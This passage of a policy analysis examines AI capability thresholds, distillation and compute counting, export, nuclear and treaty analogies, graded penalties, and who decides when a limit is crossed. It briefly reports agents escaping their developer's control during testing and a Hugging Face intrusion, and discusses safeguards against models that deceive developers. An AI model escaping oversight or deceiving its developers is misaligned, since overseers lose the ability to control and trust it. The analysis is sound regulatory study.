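The amended law has no distillation clause. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's definition almost word for word, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the clause's removal among the changes that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. M will therefore be under the threshold in New York too.

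The European Commission counts more computation. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally include all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a model trains on generated data that the public can't access, the provider must count the computation used to generate it, including any discarded samples. The provider doesn't have to count the training of a teacher model used in distillation. M's total in Europe is therefore 7.8×10^25 FLOP, which is far above the 10^25 threshold and would be even without the generated data.

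Under R's higher ceiling, the Commission's method could change the result. Suppose M's developer kept one in five outputs, and the 10^25 FLOP covered only those. Generating all the outputs would have taken 5×10^25 FLOP, which would bring M's total to 1.18×10^26 and put it over the ceiling. The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the true total could be 1.01×10^26 when the reported total is 7.8×10^25.

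Publicly accessible generated data doesn't count, because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. T's developer could therefore reduce M's total to 6.8×10^25 by publishing T's outputs. But this would also give the data to its rivals, so few companies would want to do it with their best material.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, supports a similar approach. It recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to changes in a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions based on clear criteria. It also acknowledges that synthetic data has weakened the link between a model's early training and its ability.

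The Commission normally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For T, that would be 10^26 FLOP. If the company doesn't know T's total and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The company therefore has a good reason to ask T's developer for the total, which the developer has little reason to disclose.

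The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission expects to update its list of exclusions as technology changes.

### Export law: products, parts and smuggled chips

American export law has separate rules for products made with controlled technology, products that contain controlled parts, and goods already exported illegally.

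Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can need an American licence if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. In 2020 the American government extended the rule so that chipmakers outside the United States needed a licence to make many chips for the Chinese company Huawei with American tools, even if the finished chips contained nothing American. The principle is that a country that supplies an essential tool may set conditions on what others make with it.

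The word "direct" limits how far those conditions reach, because the regulations define a direct product as the immediate product of the technology. A similar rule for AI would cover M, which learned from T, but not necessarily a model that learned from M. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have extended the foreign direct product rule to some model weights produced abroad with advanced chips.

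Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product going to most destinations falls under American rules if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. The threshold is 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea, and any amount of some sensitive content is enough. A machine worth $1 million with $150,000 of controlled American parts could therefore go to Brazil without an American licence but not to Iran. If a regulator applied these percentages to M's computation, the 13% that went into generating T's outputs would be above the 10% threshold but below the 25% one.

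Unlike those two rules, General Prohibition Ten assumes wrongdoing. It forbids people to buy, sell, use or service an item subject to the export rules if they know that someone has exported it illegally or is about to. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could break this rule, because their makers had probably used American technology without the necessary licence. The principle is that people shouldn't knowingly benefit from a breach, even one they didn't commit. But the prohibition applies to the chip, and a model trained on the chip is a separate item.

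Claims about the Chinese company DeepSeek show why the difference matters. In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that DeepSeek had large numbers of restricted H100 chips. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips. In February 2026 another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but declined to explain how the government knew. Claims from unnamed officials are weak evidence, particularly when their government is debating how strict its chip controls should be.

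Even if the claims are true, General Prohibition Ten would mainly apply to people who knowingly handled or used the chips. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, and American export rules generally don't cover published information, so an ordinary user who downloaded the weights would probably not break the prohibition. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the Commerce Department put the data centre company Megaspeed on its Entity List after allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. The listing restricts what suppliers may send to Megaspeed but doesn't affect models that customers have already trained.

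It would also be hard to say which model was made with the illegal chips. A company with both lawful and smuggled chips could train its published model on the lawful ones and move all its other work to the smuggled ones. The published model's training records would list only lawful chips, although the company could not have spared those chips without the smuggled ones.

### Nuclear law: conditions that follow the material

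Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that material for peaceful use doesn't go into weapons. The Agency's 1965 system, as later extended, covers material produced by using safeguarded material, as well as material produced in a main nuclear plant that a state received "wholly or substantially" through an Agency project. If a safeguarded reactor produces plutonium, that plutonium is covered, and so is any new plutonium produced when a second reactor burns it as fuel. Safeguards end only in certain cases, such as when the material has been used up or diluted until nobody could use it for a weapon.

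Some uranium suppliers add their own conditions, which apply in proportion to the share they supplied. If a quarter of the uranium in a reactor is Australian, Australia applies its conditions to a quarter of the plutonium produced. Plutonium is much easier to divide this way than a model, because engineers can calculate how much of it a reactor produces.

India's first nuclear test shows what can happen when a supplier leaves its conditions vague. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully, but there were no international inspections. In 1974 India used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful. A company that sells access to T would do better to state beforehand whether customers may train models on T's outputs and what they must report if they do.

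Nuclear safeguards track plutonium because it can be used in a weapon wherever it came from. They don't forbid a state to have plutonium, but they require the state to account for it. T's outputs may pass on its hacking ability, or they may only teach M to write clear French. Nuclear law therefore supports keeping track of models trained on T's outputs more strongly than it supports banning them.

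### Data law: models built on unlawful data

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and made companies destroy models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. According to the FTC, the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It had also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its face recognition technology. The settlement required Everalbum to delete models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with the biometric data it had collected from users. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms derived from data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

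The words "in whole or in part" cover every contribution, however small, so that a company can't keep what it gained by breaking the law. But these were settlements, so no court had to decide whether deletion was proportionate. The orders also bound the companies that had broken the rules, so they provide little support for taking a model away from a later developer who had no part in the breach.

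Europe's data protection authorities have considered later developers. In *Opinion 28/2024*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, examined what should happen when a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully. It distinguished three situations:

- The model still contains personal data and the same company goes on using it. The authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
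- The model still contains personal data and another company uses it. The authority should consider whether that company made an appropriate check on how the developer had trained the model, for example by looking at where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach.
- The developer has made the model truly anonymous before its later use. If that use involves no personal data, the original breach should not affect its lawfulness.

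The Board's principle is that a breach matters later if its harm continues in the model. The original developer can face a penalty even if the model is now anonymous, and in serious cases an authority can order a model deleted. For M, the equivalent question is whether it still has the dangerous ability that T should not have made available. That may be as hard to establish as anonymity, because both require showing that something is absent from a model.

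### Whether T should count against M

The best argument for counting T is that developers can use distillation to get around a limit on computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that developers with little computing power can use richer companies' models by training on data those models generate. Under R, a single company could even lawfully train T, never release it, and sell a series of students that each stay under 10^26 FLOP.

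R's cyber test reduces this problem, because a student that inherits T's hacking skill should score too high to pass. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no such test, so it is more vulnerable to the problem. A regulator that uses computation only to decide which models to examine could solve most of the problem by also examining any model that learned substantially from a teacher over the limit.

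Counting T could also deter breaches, but taking M off the market may deter less than expected. Suppose a developer expects M to earn $200 million and the regulator discovers one breach in four. If the only penalty is losing the model and its earnings, the developer can still expect to keep $150 million. A fine would have to make up the difference, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation would cover little of it.

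Opponents can reply that M may be harmless whatever its history. If T was over the limit because it was good at hacking, and M learned only translation from it, banning M protects nobody. This is a strong objection to a ban but a weaker one to further testing, because M's history is evidence about its ability. M's score of 11 tasks gave a probability of about 9% that it was over the limit, just below a cautious regulator's cut-off of 10%. If learning from a teacher like T doubled the odds, the probability would rise to about 17%, and the regulator would require a licence.

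It is also difficult to prove what a model learned from. Records of chip use might show how much computation M took, but not who wrote its training text. M's developer might not know either, if it bought a dataset from a broker. In its yearly review of SB 53's definitions, the California Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered. Outsiders would struggle to do that if the definition depended on a model's full history. A legislature could still require developers to keep records of large purchases of generated text, and require companies that sell access to models above the limit to keep records of their largest customers.

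Such records would miss customers who hide their identity. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training their models on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, conducted through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a regulator counted only the inputs that developers declared, the burden would fall on honest companies alone.

Later users are the most likely to suffer unfairly. A hospital might have built its appointment system on M without knowing that T existed. It is reasonable to expect a large software company to choose its suppliers more carefully if it could lose a model with an unlawful history, because it can ask for M's training records. A hospital has neither the staff nor the bargaining power to do this. The European Board's approach, which adjusts the checks expected of a company to the circumstances, seems fairer than a rule that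 treats both alike.

### Punishing the maker and restricting the model

These arguments are easier to settle if the regulator decides separately whether to punish M's developer and whether to restrict M. The first decision should depend on what the developer did and knew, and the second on what M can do. UN inspectors in Iraq could similarly object both to the illegal import of missile engines and to the range of the missiles. The table applies this distinction to M.

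| | Tests show that M is below the ability limit | M is above the limit, or the tests are inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Developer knew that T was unlawful | Fine larger than the expected gain; users keep M | The same fine; M needs a licence |
| Developer had no reason to know | No penalty; users keep M | No penalty; M needs a licence |

The developer that knew about T should also have to hand over what it earned from M, so that it doesn't profit while its customers keep using M. If M turns out to need a licence, users who had no part in the breach could have a few months to replace it, unless M is dangerous enough to withdraw at once.

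R could count the computation T used to generate data for M, including data that was later discarded, because M's developer can find out roughly how much data it ordered. It would be better to leave out the computation used to train T, since M's developer may never learn that figure and would have to split it with an unknown number of other student models. M's total would then be 7.8×10^25 FLOP, and its link to T would be a reason to test it more thoroughly. If R is also meant to stop developers from training models like T in private, it needs a separate limit on training, because restricting M does not affect the copy of T on T's developer's computers.

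The regulator has fewer options if M's developer has published the weights. It cannot take M back from people who have downloaded it, so an order to delete it would affect only the developer and the companies that obey. A fine would still work if the developer has money and is within the regulator's jurisdiction.

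## Telling a partial violation from a total one

Suppose the developer releases the invented model M without a licence, and the best test available at the time gives it a score of 18 tasks out of 80, or 22.5%. Training M took 6.8×10^25 FLOP, which is under rule R's ceiling of 10^26. The developer might call the release half a violation, because M meets one of R's two conditions. The regulator might call it a complete violation, because R allows release without a licence only if a model meets both.

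### Four meanings of "partial"

People call a violation partial when a model exceeds a numerical limit by a small amount, when it fails only one of several conditions, when the developer quickly corrects a crossing, or when a model has reached a dangerous capability and only some of the required safeguards are in place. These cases call for different responses.

If M solves 16 tasks, it is one over the limit. Under R, the developer needs a licence whether M solves 16 tasks or 60, but the size of the excess still matters for the penalty because a model that solves 60 can do far more damage. A score of 16 is also too close to the limit to show that M's true success rate is above it. The American and Soviet governments allowed for small excesses by agreeing not to count one or two slight, unintended breaches of their 150-kiloton limit each year.

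Whether failing one condition matters depends on how the rule joins its conditions. R permits a model only if it meets both, so at 22.5% M loses its permission entirely. If R instead required a licence only for models that exceeded both limits, as the October 2022 chip rule did with processing and link speed, M would be lawful without one. Meeting the other condition is also a poor reason to lower M's fine, since a model that hacks well is just as dangerous if it took few resources to train.

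**A brief crossing.** Suppose M solved 13 tasks at release, and its developer later gave customers a new tool that let M solve 18. The developer noticed and withdrew the tool after three days. R was broken for those three days, but if M runs only on the developer's computers, withdrawing the tool mostly ended the danger, and the developer can check its logs for misuse. If customers had downloaded M and the tool, they could keep using both, so the danger would continue after the withdrawal.

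**Missing safeguards.** Suppose a trigger requires five safeguards before the release of any model that solves more than 15 tasks. M solves 18, and its developer has built three of the five. There is no violation while M stays unreleased, because crossing the threshold only creates a duty to have the safeguards in place by release. If the developer releases M now, it breaks the rule because two safeguards are missing. Under a ban on developing any such model, M is unlawful as soon as it can solve more than 15 tasks. The three safeguards may reduce the penalty, but even all five would not make M lawful. Under R itself, M needs a licence whatever safeguards it has, though they may help it get one.

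OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses both approaches. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before deployment, so incomplete safeguards are acceptable during development. At the Critical level, the company promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a higher standard.

M's score of 22.5% is slightly over the limit and fails one condition. But the score is inconclusive, so any fine should wait for a second test.

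### Material breach in treaty law

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a breach is serious enough to end a treaty if it is "material". A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without a legal ground, or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty".

This definition depends on which provision a state violates and has no stated minimum for how severe the violation must be. If R were a treaty, filing a licence form a week late would probably not be a material breach, while releasing a model that solves 16 tasks could be one, because the limit on hacking ability is essential to R's purpose. Lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision is enough.

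A material breach doesn't end a treaty automatically. In a treaty between two states, it entitles the other state to terminate or suspend the treaty, in whole or in part. If there are more parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement, and a state that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as might happen if one member of a disarmament treaty began to rearm. Before terminating or suspending a treaty, a state must normally notify the other parties and wait three months. If the treaty has its own rules on breaches, those still apply.

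The International Court of Justice applied these principles in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary, citing environmental dangers, suspended and then abandoned its part of the work in 1989. Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory in November 1991. In May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated, and that October Czechoslovakia diverted the river.

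The court found that both countries had broken the treaty. Hungary had no right to abandon the work. Czechoslovakia could lawfully build its substitute but not put it into operation, because doing so took 80 to 90% of the river's water for its own use, which was out of proportion to Hungary's breach. Hungary's termination had no effect, because it came five months before the diversion, when Czechoslovakia had only prepared to break the treaty, and because Hungary had helped to cause the situation by its own earlier breach. The treaty therefore remained in force, and the court told Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken over Czechoslovakia's obligations, to negotiate a way to carry out the treaty's aims.

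By the court's reasoning, a regulator could not punish M's developer under R for training a model that it might later release without a licence. The unlawful act under R is the release, just as the unlawful act under the treaty was the diversion of the Danube. Preparation can be dangerous in itself, as the intrusion at Hugging Face showed, but a drafter worried about that should limit training or testing directly. The court's ruling on the diversion also suggests that a developer's breach does not entitle a regulator to impose whatever penalty it likes.

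### The Iran nuclear agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. One aim was to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The American government described the agreement as political commitments and not a treaty, so Article 60 did not formally apply. But the participants faced the same question of when a breach becomes serious enough to end the deal.

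The main limits concerned enriched uranium, in which the share of uranium-235 is higher than the natural 0.7%. Iran could enrich to 3.67%, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. It could keep 300 kg of enriched uranium in the form of a gaseous compound, an amount that contains 202.8 kg of uranium itself. The agreement also listed Iran's estimated need for heavy water as 130 tonnes and required Iran to offer any surplus for export. Some reactors use heavy water, and it can help a country produce plutonium.

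The figures in the table come from inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

| Date | What Iran did | Compared with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Held 130.9 tonnes of heavy water | 0.7% over |
| November 2016 | Held 130.1 tonnes of heavy water | 0.1% over |
| July 1, 2019 | Held 205 kg of enriched uranium | 1.1% over |
| July 8, 2019 | Enriched uranium to about 4.5% | Limit of 3.67% |
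| January 2021 | Enriched uranium to 20% | Limit of 3.67% |
| April 2021 | Enriched uranium to 60% | Limit of 3.67% |
| May 2025 | Held about 9,250 kg of enriched uranium, including about 409 kg enriched to 60% | About 46 times the limit |

The excesses of February 2016 and July 1, 2019 were almost the same size, but the participants treated them very differently. In 2016 Iran sent 20 tonnes of heavy water abroad within about a week of the first excess, and it shipped 11 tonnes to Oman after a second excess that year. The Agency's head, Yukiya Amano, expressed concern and urged Iran to avoid further excesses. Critics of the agreement called the 2016 excesses violations, while Iran could reply that 130 tonnes was an estimate of its needs and not a strict limit. The agreement continued as before.

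President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the Agency was still reporting that Iran kept to its main nuclear limits. A year later Iran announced that it would stop observing the limits in stages unless the remaining participants protected its oil sales and banking. The 1.1% excess in 2019 was therefore the start of a declared policy, and Iran did not plan to correct it unless it got something in return.

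Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% comes early, so enrichment percentages understate Iran's first moves and overstate its later ones. By the standard formula, with waste containing 0.3% uranium-235, reaching 3.67% takes about 59% of the work needed to reach 90%. Reaching 4.5% takes about 65%, reaching 20% takes 89% and reaching 60% takes 97%. The step from 3.67% to 4.5% therefore completed about a seventh of the remaining work, and the step to 20% completed most of the rest.

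The participants never agreed on when the breach became total. Iran denied any breach and considered the American withdrawal the total violation. A clause of the agreement recorded Iran's position that it could stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part" if sanctions returned, and Iran described each step it took as reversible.

The United States left the agreement mainly because it considered the terms too weak, and Iran had not yet exceeded the uranium limits. In 2020 the United States declared Iran in "significant non-performance", the agreement's phrase for a failure serious enough to bring back UN sanctions. Most members of the Security Council held that a country that had left the agreement could no longer use its procedure for bringing sanctions back.

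Britain, France and Germany began the agreement's dispute procedure in January 2020 but kept trying to save the agreement even after Iran started enriching uranium to 60%. They declared significant non-performance only in August 2025, less than two months before their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire. The sanctions returned in late September, though Iran, Russia and China said this had no legal effect.

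Judged by the agreement's purpose, Iran's violation probably became total in early 2021. In January Iran began enriching uranium to 20%, in February it cut back the inspections it had accepted under the agreement, and in April it began enriching to 60%. After that, the limits and inspections could no longer keep Iran a year away from having the material for a bomb. The diplomatic judgment came more than four years later, partly because governments still hoped to negotiate and partly because of an expiry date. A rule that says only "significant" leaves room for such a delay, so a drafter who wants a prompt response should specify in advance what level or loss of access counts as total.

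### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of not putting in place the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Such safeguards are meant to stop a model that deceives its developers or works against them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so such a failure would also have violated California law.

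OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It also said it had no evidence that the model had such autonomy.

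The framework's text gives some support to both readings. Its list of safeguards for the High cyber level includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, without any condition about autonomy, which favours the Midas Project's reading. However, the column beside it, which describes the risk, mentions the combination with long-range autonomy. A separate table also requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. This favours OpenAI's reading, because the requirement would add little for cyber models if they already needed the safeguards, though it would still matter for models that are High only in biology.

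The framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments a company can make that a misaligned model would be safe. Even on the Midas Project's reading, therefore, OpenAI might have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long. The dispute would then be more about whether OpenAI had to prove the lack of autonomy, and whether it had done so, than about whether safeguards were due.

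OpenAI's case on that point was weak. It admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months but checked the records only afterwards, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards. The company also applied different standards of proof to the same model. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level, but treated autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it.

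The outside tests gave mixed results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Irregular's test is closer to the framework's definition, which requires a complete operation, so OpenAI may well have been right about the model. But it would have been safer to settle the wording and publish the evidence before the release.

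Nolan reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that he did not find the text ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty over the release has become public.

After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, the Midas Project renewed its complaint (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His argument is much stronger for those models than for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was five months older and had not shown the same behaviour. Capital's Romanian report *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* describes a different allegation the group made in September.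 OpenAI had promised in a newer framework to give each model a risk level in four categories, including loss of control, and the group found no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied any violation and pointed to its assessments under the older Preparedness Framework.

If the Midas Project was right in February, OpenAI's violation was leaving out some safeguards. The company had protections against misuse by customers and some monitoring of its own staff's use, but it lacked full protection against the model itself. A fair penalty would depend on how much risk the missing protection added, and nobody has published an estimate.

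### Graded fines in Europe and California

The EU AI Act and SB 53 both allow small penalties for small violations, but their upper limits differ greatly. For a company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million (3% of turnover) under the EU AI Act and $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

The European law gives more guidance than SB 53 on how large a fine should be. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent violation, and it must consider the violation's nature, gravity and duration. A developer that crossed a threshold by accident, after careful testing, might pay nothing. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 mentions severity but has no comparable list of factors for setting the fine. It does excuse a misleading statement if the developer made it in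 good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher maximum helps with a developer that makes the same small mistake every year, though $3 million is still little for the largest companies.

When a law sets a penalty for each violation, the total depends on how the court counts violations. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion, which relies on other state laws, seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The article also reports that the complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted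 every misleading statement to every customer, they could be far higher.

The state also seeks any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. Either could matter more than the penalties. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

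### Graded consequences or a single cliff

A rule with a cliff imposes the same heavy consequence on every crossing, however small. Its main advantage is that nobody can bargain over it. A developer knows that 16 tasks means no release, and doesn't need to guess how lenient the regulator will be. But regulators may be reluctant to impose a penalty that is much too heavy for the case. The procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran was a cliff, since it brought all of them back at once. Nobody used it when Iran exceeded its heavy water limit by 0.9 tonnes, and the Europeans still hadn't used it four years after Iran began enriching uranium to 60%.

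Imposing the same penalty for every crossing also discourages honest reporting. Suppose M's developer discovers after release that a new tool raises M's score to 18, and thinks the regulator has a one-in-four chance of finding out. If the penalty is $100 million, staying silent costs $25 million on average, while reporting costs $100 million. Reporting becomes cheaper if the rule cuts the penalty to $5 million for developers who promptly report and correct a crossing. This works only if developers who hide a crossing still face the $100 million penalty.

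The main danger of graded consequences is that they can gradually weaken a limit. Suppose a regulator tolerates any excess of up to 10%, and developers each time treat the highest tolerated figure as the new limit. After five rounds, R's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP has become 1.6×10^26. Iran's steps had a similar effect, since each went only modestly beyond the last and none seemed worth abandoning negotiations over. The comparison is imperfect because Iran had lost much of what it was promised before it took the first step, whereas a developer who breaks R has usually received everything the rule offers.

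Companies can also treat a small fine as the price of breaking the rule. A company that expects to earn $30 million from releasing a model a month early will skip the safeguards and pay a $1 million fine, and the public may then see the fine as proof that the law works.

To guard against both problems, a regulator should measure any tolerance from the original limit, so that excesses can't build on one another, and take away whatever the developer gained from the violation before adding a fine. Penalties should also rise with repeat violations, as in New York, and rise steeply when a developer hides a crossing or announces that it will ignore the limit.

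A cliff makes the most sense for irreversible steps. If M's developer runs M on its own computers, the regulator can start with a warning and a deadline, because the regulator can still stop the model later. If the developer wants to publish the weights of a model that is clearly over the limit, a penalty that starts small will come too late, and R should forbid publication until the developer has a licence.

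## Who decides that a limit was crossed, and how disputes were settled

Rule R does not specify who decides whether the invented model M is over the rule's limit, but somebody has to decide that it is before anyone can fine M's developer or take M off the market. Whoever decides must have access to the model, know how to interpret the tests, have no stake in the result and act while the answer still matters. The table compares five candidates.

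| Decider | Access to the model | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Usually the best on its own models | Low, because it gains from a low score | Hours or days |
| Evaluator hired by the developer | Whatever the contract allows | High in its own field | Limited by the hope of more work | Weeks |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Varies, since companies pay specialists more | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | Days in an emergency, otherwise months |
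| Court | Whatever the two sides submit | Low, so judges rely on expert witnesses | Usually the highest | Hours or days for a temporary order, years for a final ruling |
| International body | Whatever governments accept | High if governments lend specialists | Depends on which countries take part | Weeks if inspectors are already in place |

These ratings depend heavily on the law. A regulator that can't demand a version of M that doesn't refuse requests may know less about M than an evaluator whose contract gives it good access.

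### When the developer decides

Developers set most of today's capability thresholds, and they usually decide both whether a model has crossed one and what the crossing requires. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what OpenAI's framework required. A smaller, similar dispute arose in 2024 over the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That version had a threshold for autonomy, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep operating without human help. An outside critic complained that Anthropic treated this threshold as only an early warning, although the policy seemed to require stronger safeguards once a model crossed it. No model had crossed it, so Anthropic had not broken the policy. The critic argued that a company that finds its threshold too low should raise it officially.

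In October 2024 the critic withdrew the complaint after concluding that the policy was ambiguous and had not really made that commitment. Only Anthropic, the company being criticized, could have settled the question earlier.

In February 2026 Anthropic changed the policy itself. The original version, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

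- Capability levels turned out to be more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act, but its own uncertainty made a weak case for that.
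- A single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the highest levels needed. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead. Williams and Freund report a further reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*: the old policy rewarded the company for not declaring that a model had reached a higher level, because declaring it would have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or to pause.

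Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. A footnote in the old policy made an exception for competition with less careful rivals, so the pledge had always been weaker than many readers believed. Williams and Freund think openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company wouldn't follow. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that a published report in which the company admits high risk, alongside a release, won't have the same effect.

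The new version keeps the existing safeguards and adds a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic has to explain why it went ahead. An outside organisation checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. But the policy guarantees independent review of a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the text. A highly capable model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will in effect be assessing itself until both conditions are met.

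The power to rewrite a framework matters more now that SB 53 makes frameworks binding. A developer can weaken a threshold that its next model is about to cross, as long as it publishes its reasons. A legislature could let developers tighten their frameworks at any time, but require that any loosening apply only to models whose training starts afterwards. A developer could still correct a badly worded threshold, but couldn't loosen one to clear a model it had already built.

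### Evaluators who depend on the developer

Hiring an outside evaluator removes some of the developer's control over the result, but the evaluator usually wants to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters. METR is a non-profit, and fees aren't the only source of this pressure, because an evaluator that annoys a developer can also lose early access to the developer's models.

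Anthropic's draft federal bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome. This would prevent the most obvious form of influence, but evaluators could still lose future work over an unwelcome finding. An evaluator that expected to do one assessment a year for the same company, at a flat $2 million each, would lose $10 million over five years if such a finding ended the relationship.

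An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that the effect can be large. Factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that the auditors reported about 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some measurements. The auditors then reported much more honestly, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result doesn't show that random assignment would be enough without the repeat measurements. AI evaluators also care about their scientific reputation, which may make them harder to influence than the auditors in Gujarat.

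California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI oversight in 2026, according to Random Lengths News. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The state's November report recommends licensing the verification organisations and withdrawing the licence of any that lose their independence or technical skill. It also recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluators to companies. Assignment would protect evaluators best, but officials would need to choose evaluators with the right skills for each model, since a team that is good at testing a model's hacking ability may know little about biological viruses.

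### Two disputes about the range of a missile

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having ballistic missiles that could fly further than 150 km. In late 2002 UN inspectors found Iraq producing the Al Samoud 2. It was 760 mm wide, up from 500 mm in the previous version, so each metre of its body could hold about 2.3 times as much fuel. Inspectors had told Iraq in 1994 that it could not make the missile wider than 600 mm. The width limit was in effect a proxy for range, since anyone can check a missile's width with a tape measure, but establishing its range takes test flights or calculation.

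Iraq itself declared that the missile had flown beyond 150 km in 13 tests, by up to 33 km. *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, a report from February 2003, puts the total number of tests at 40, while a later American account puts it at 23. Iraq objected that the missiles would not fly as far with a full load of warheads and guidance equipment. Global Policy Forum quoted one specialist who said that Iraq had a point and another, a former inspector, who said that a missile's range is very hard to determine precisely, because it depends on the payload and the flight path.

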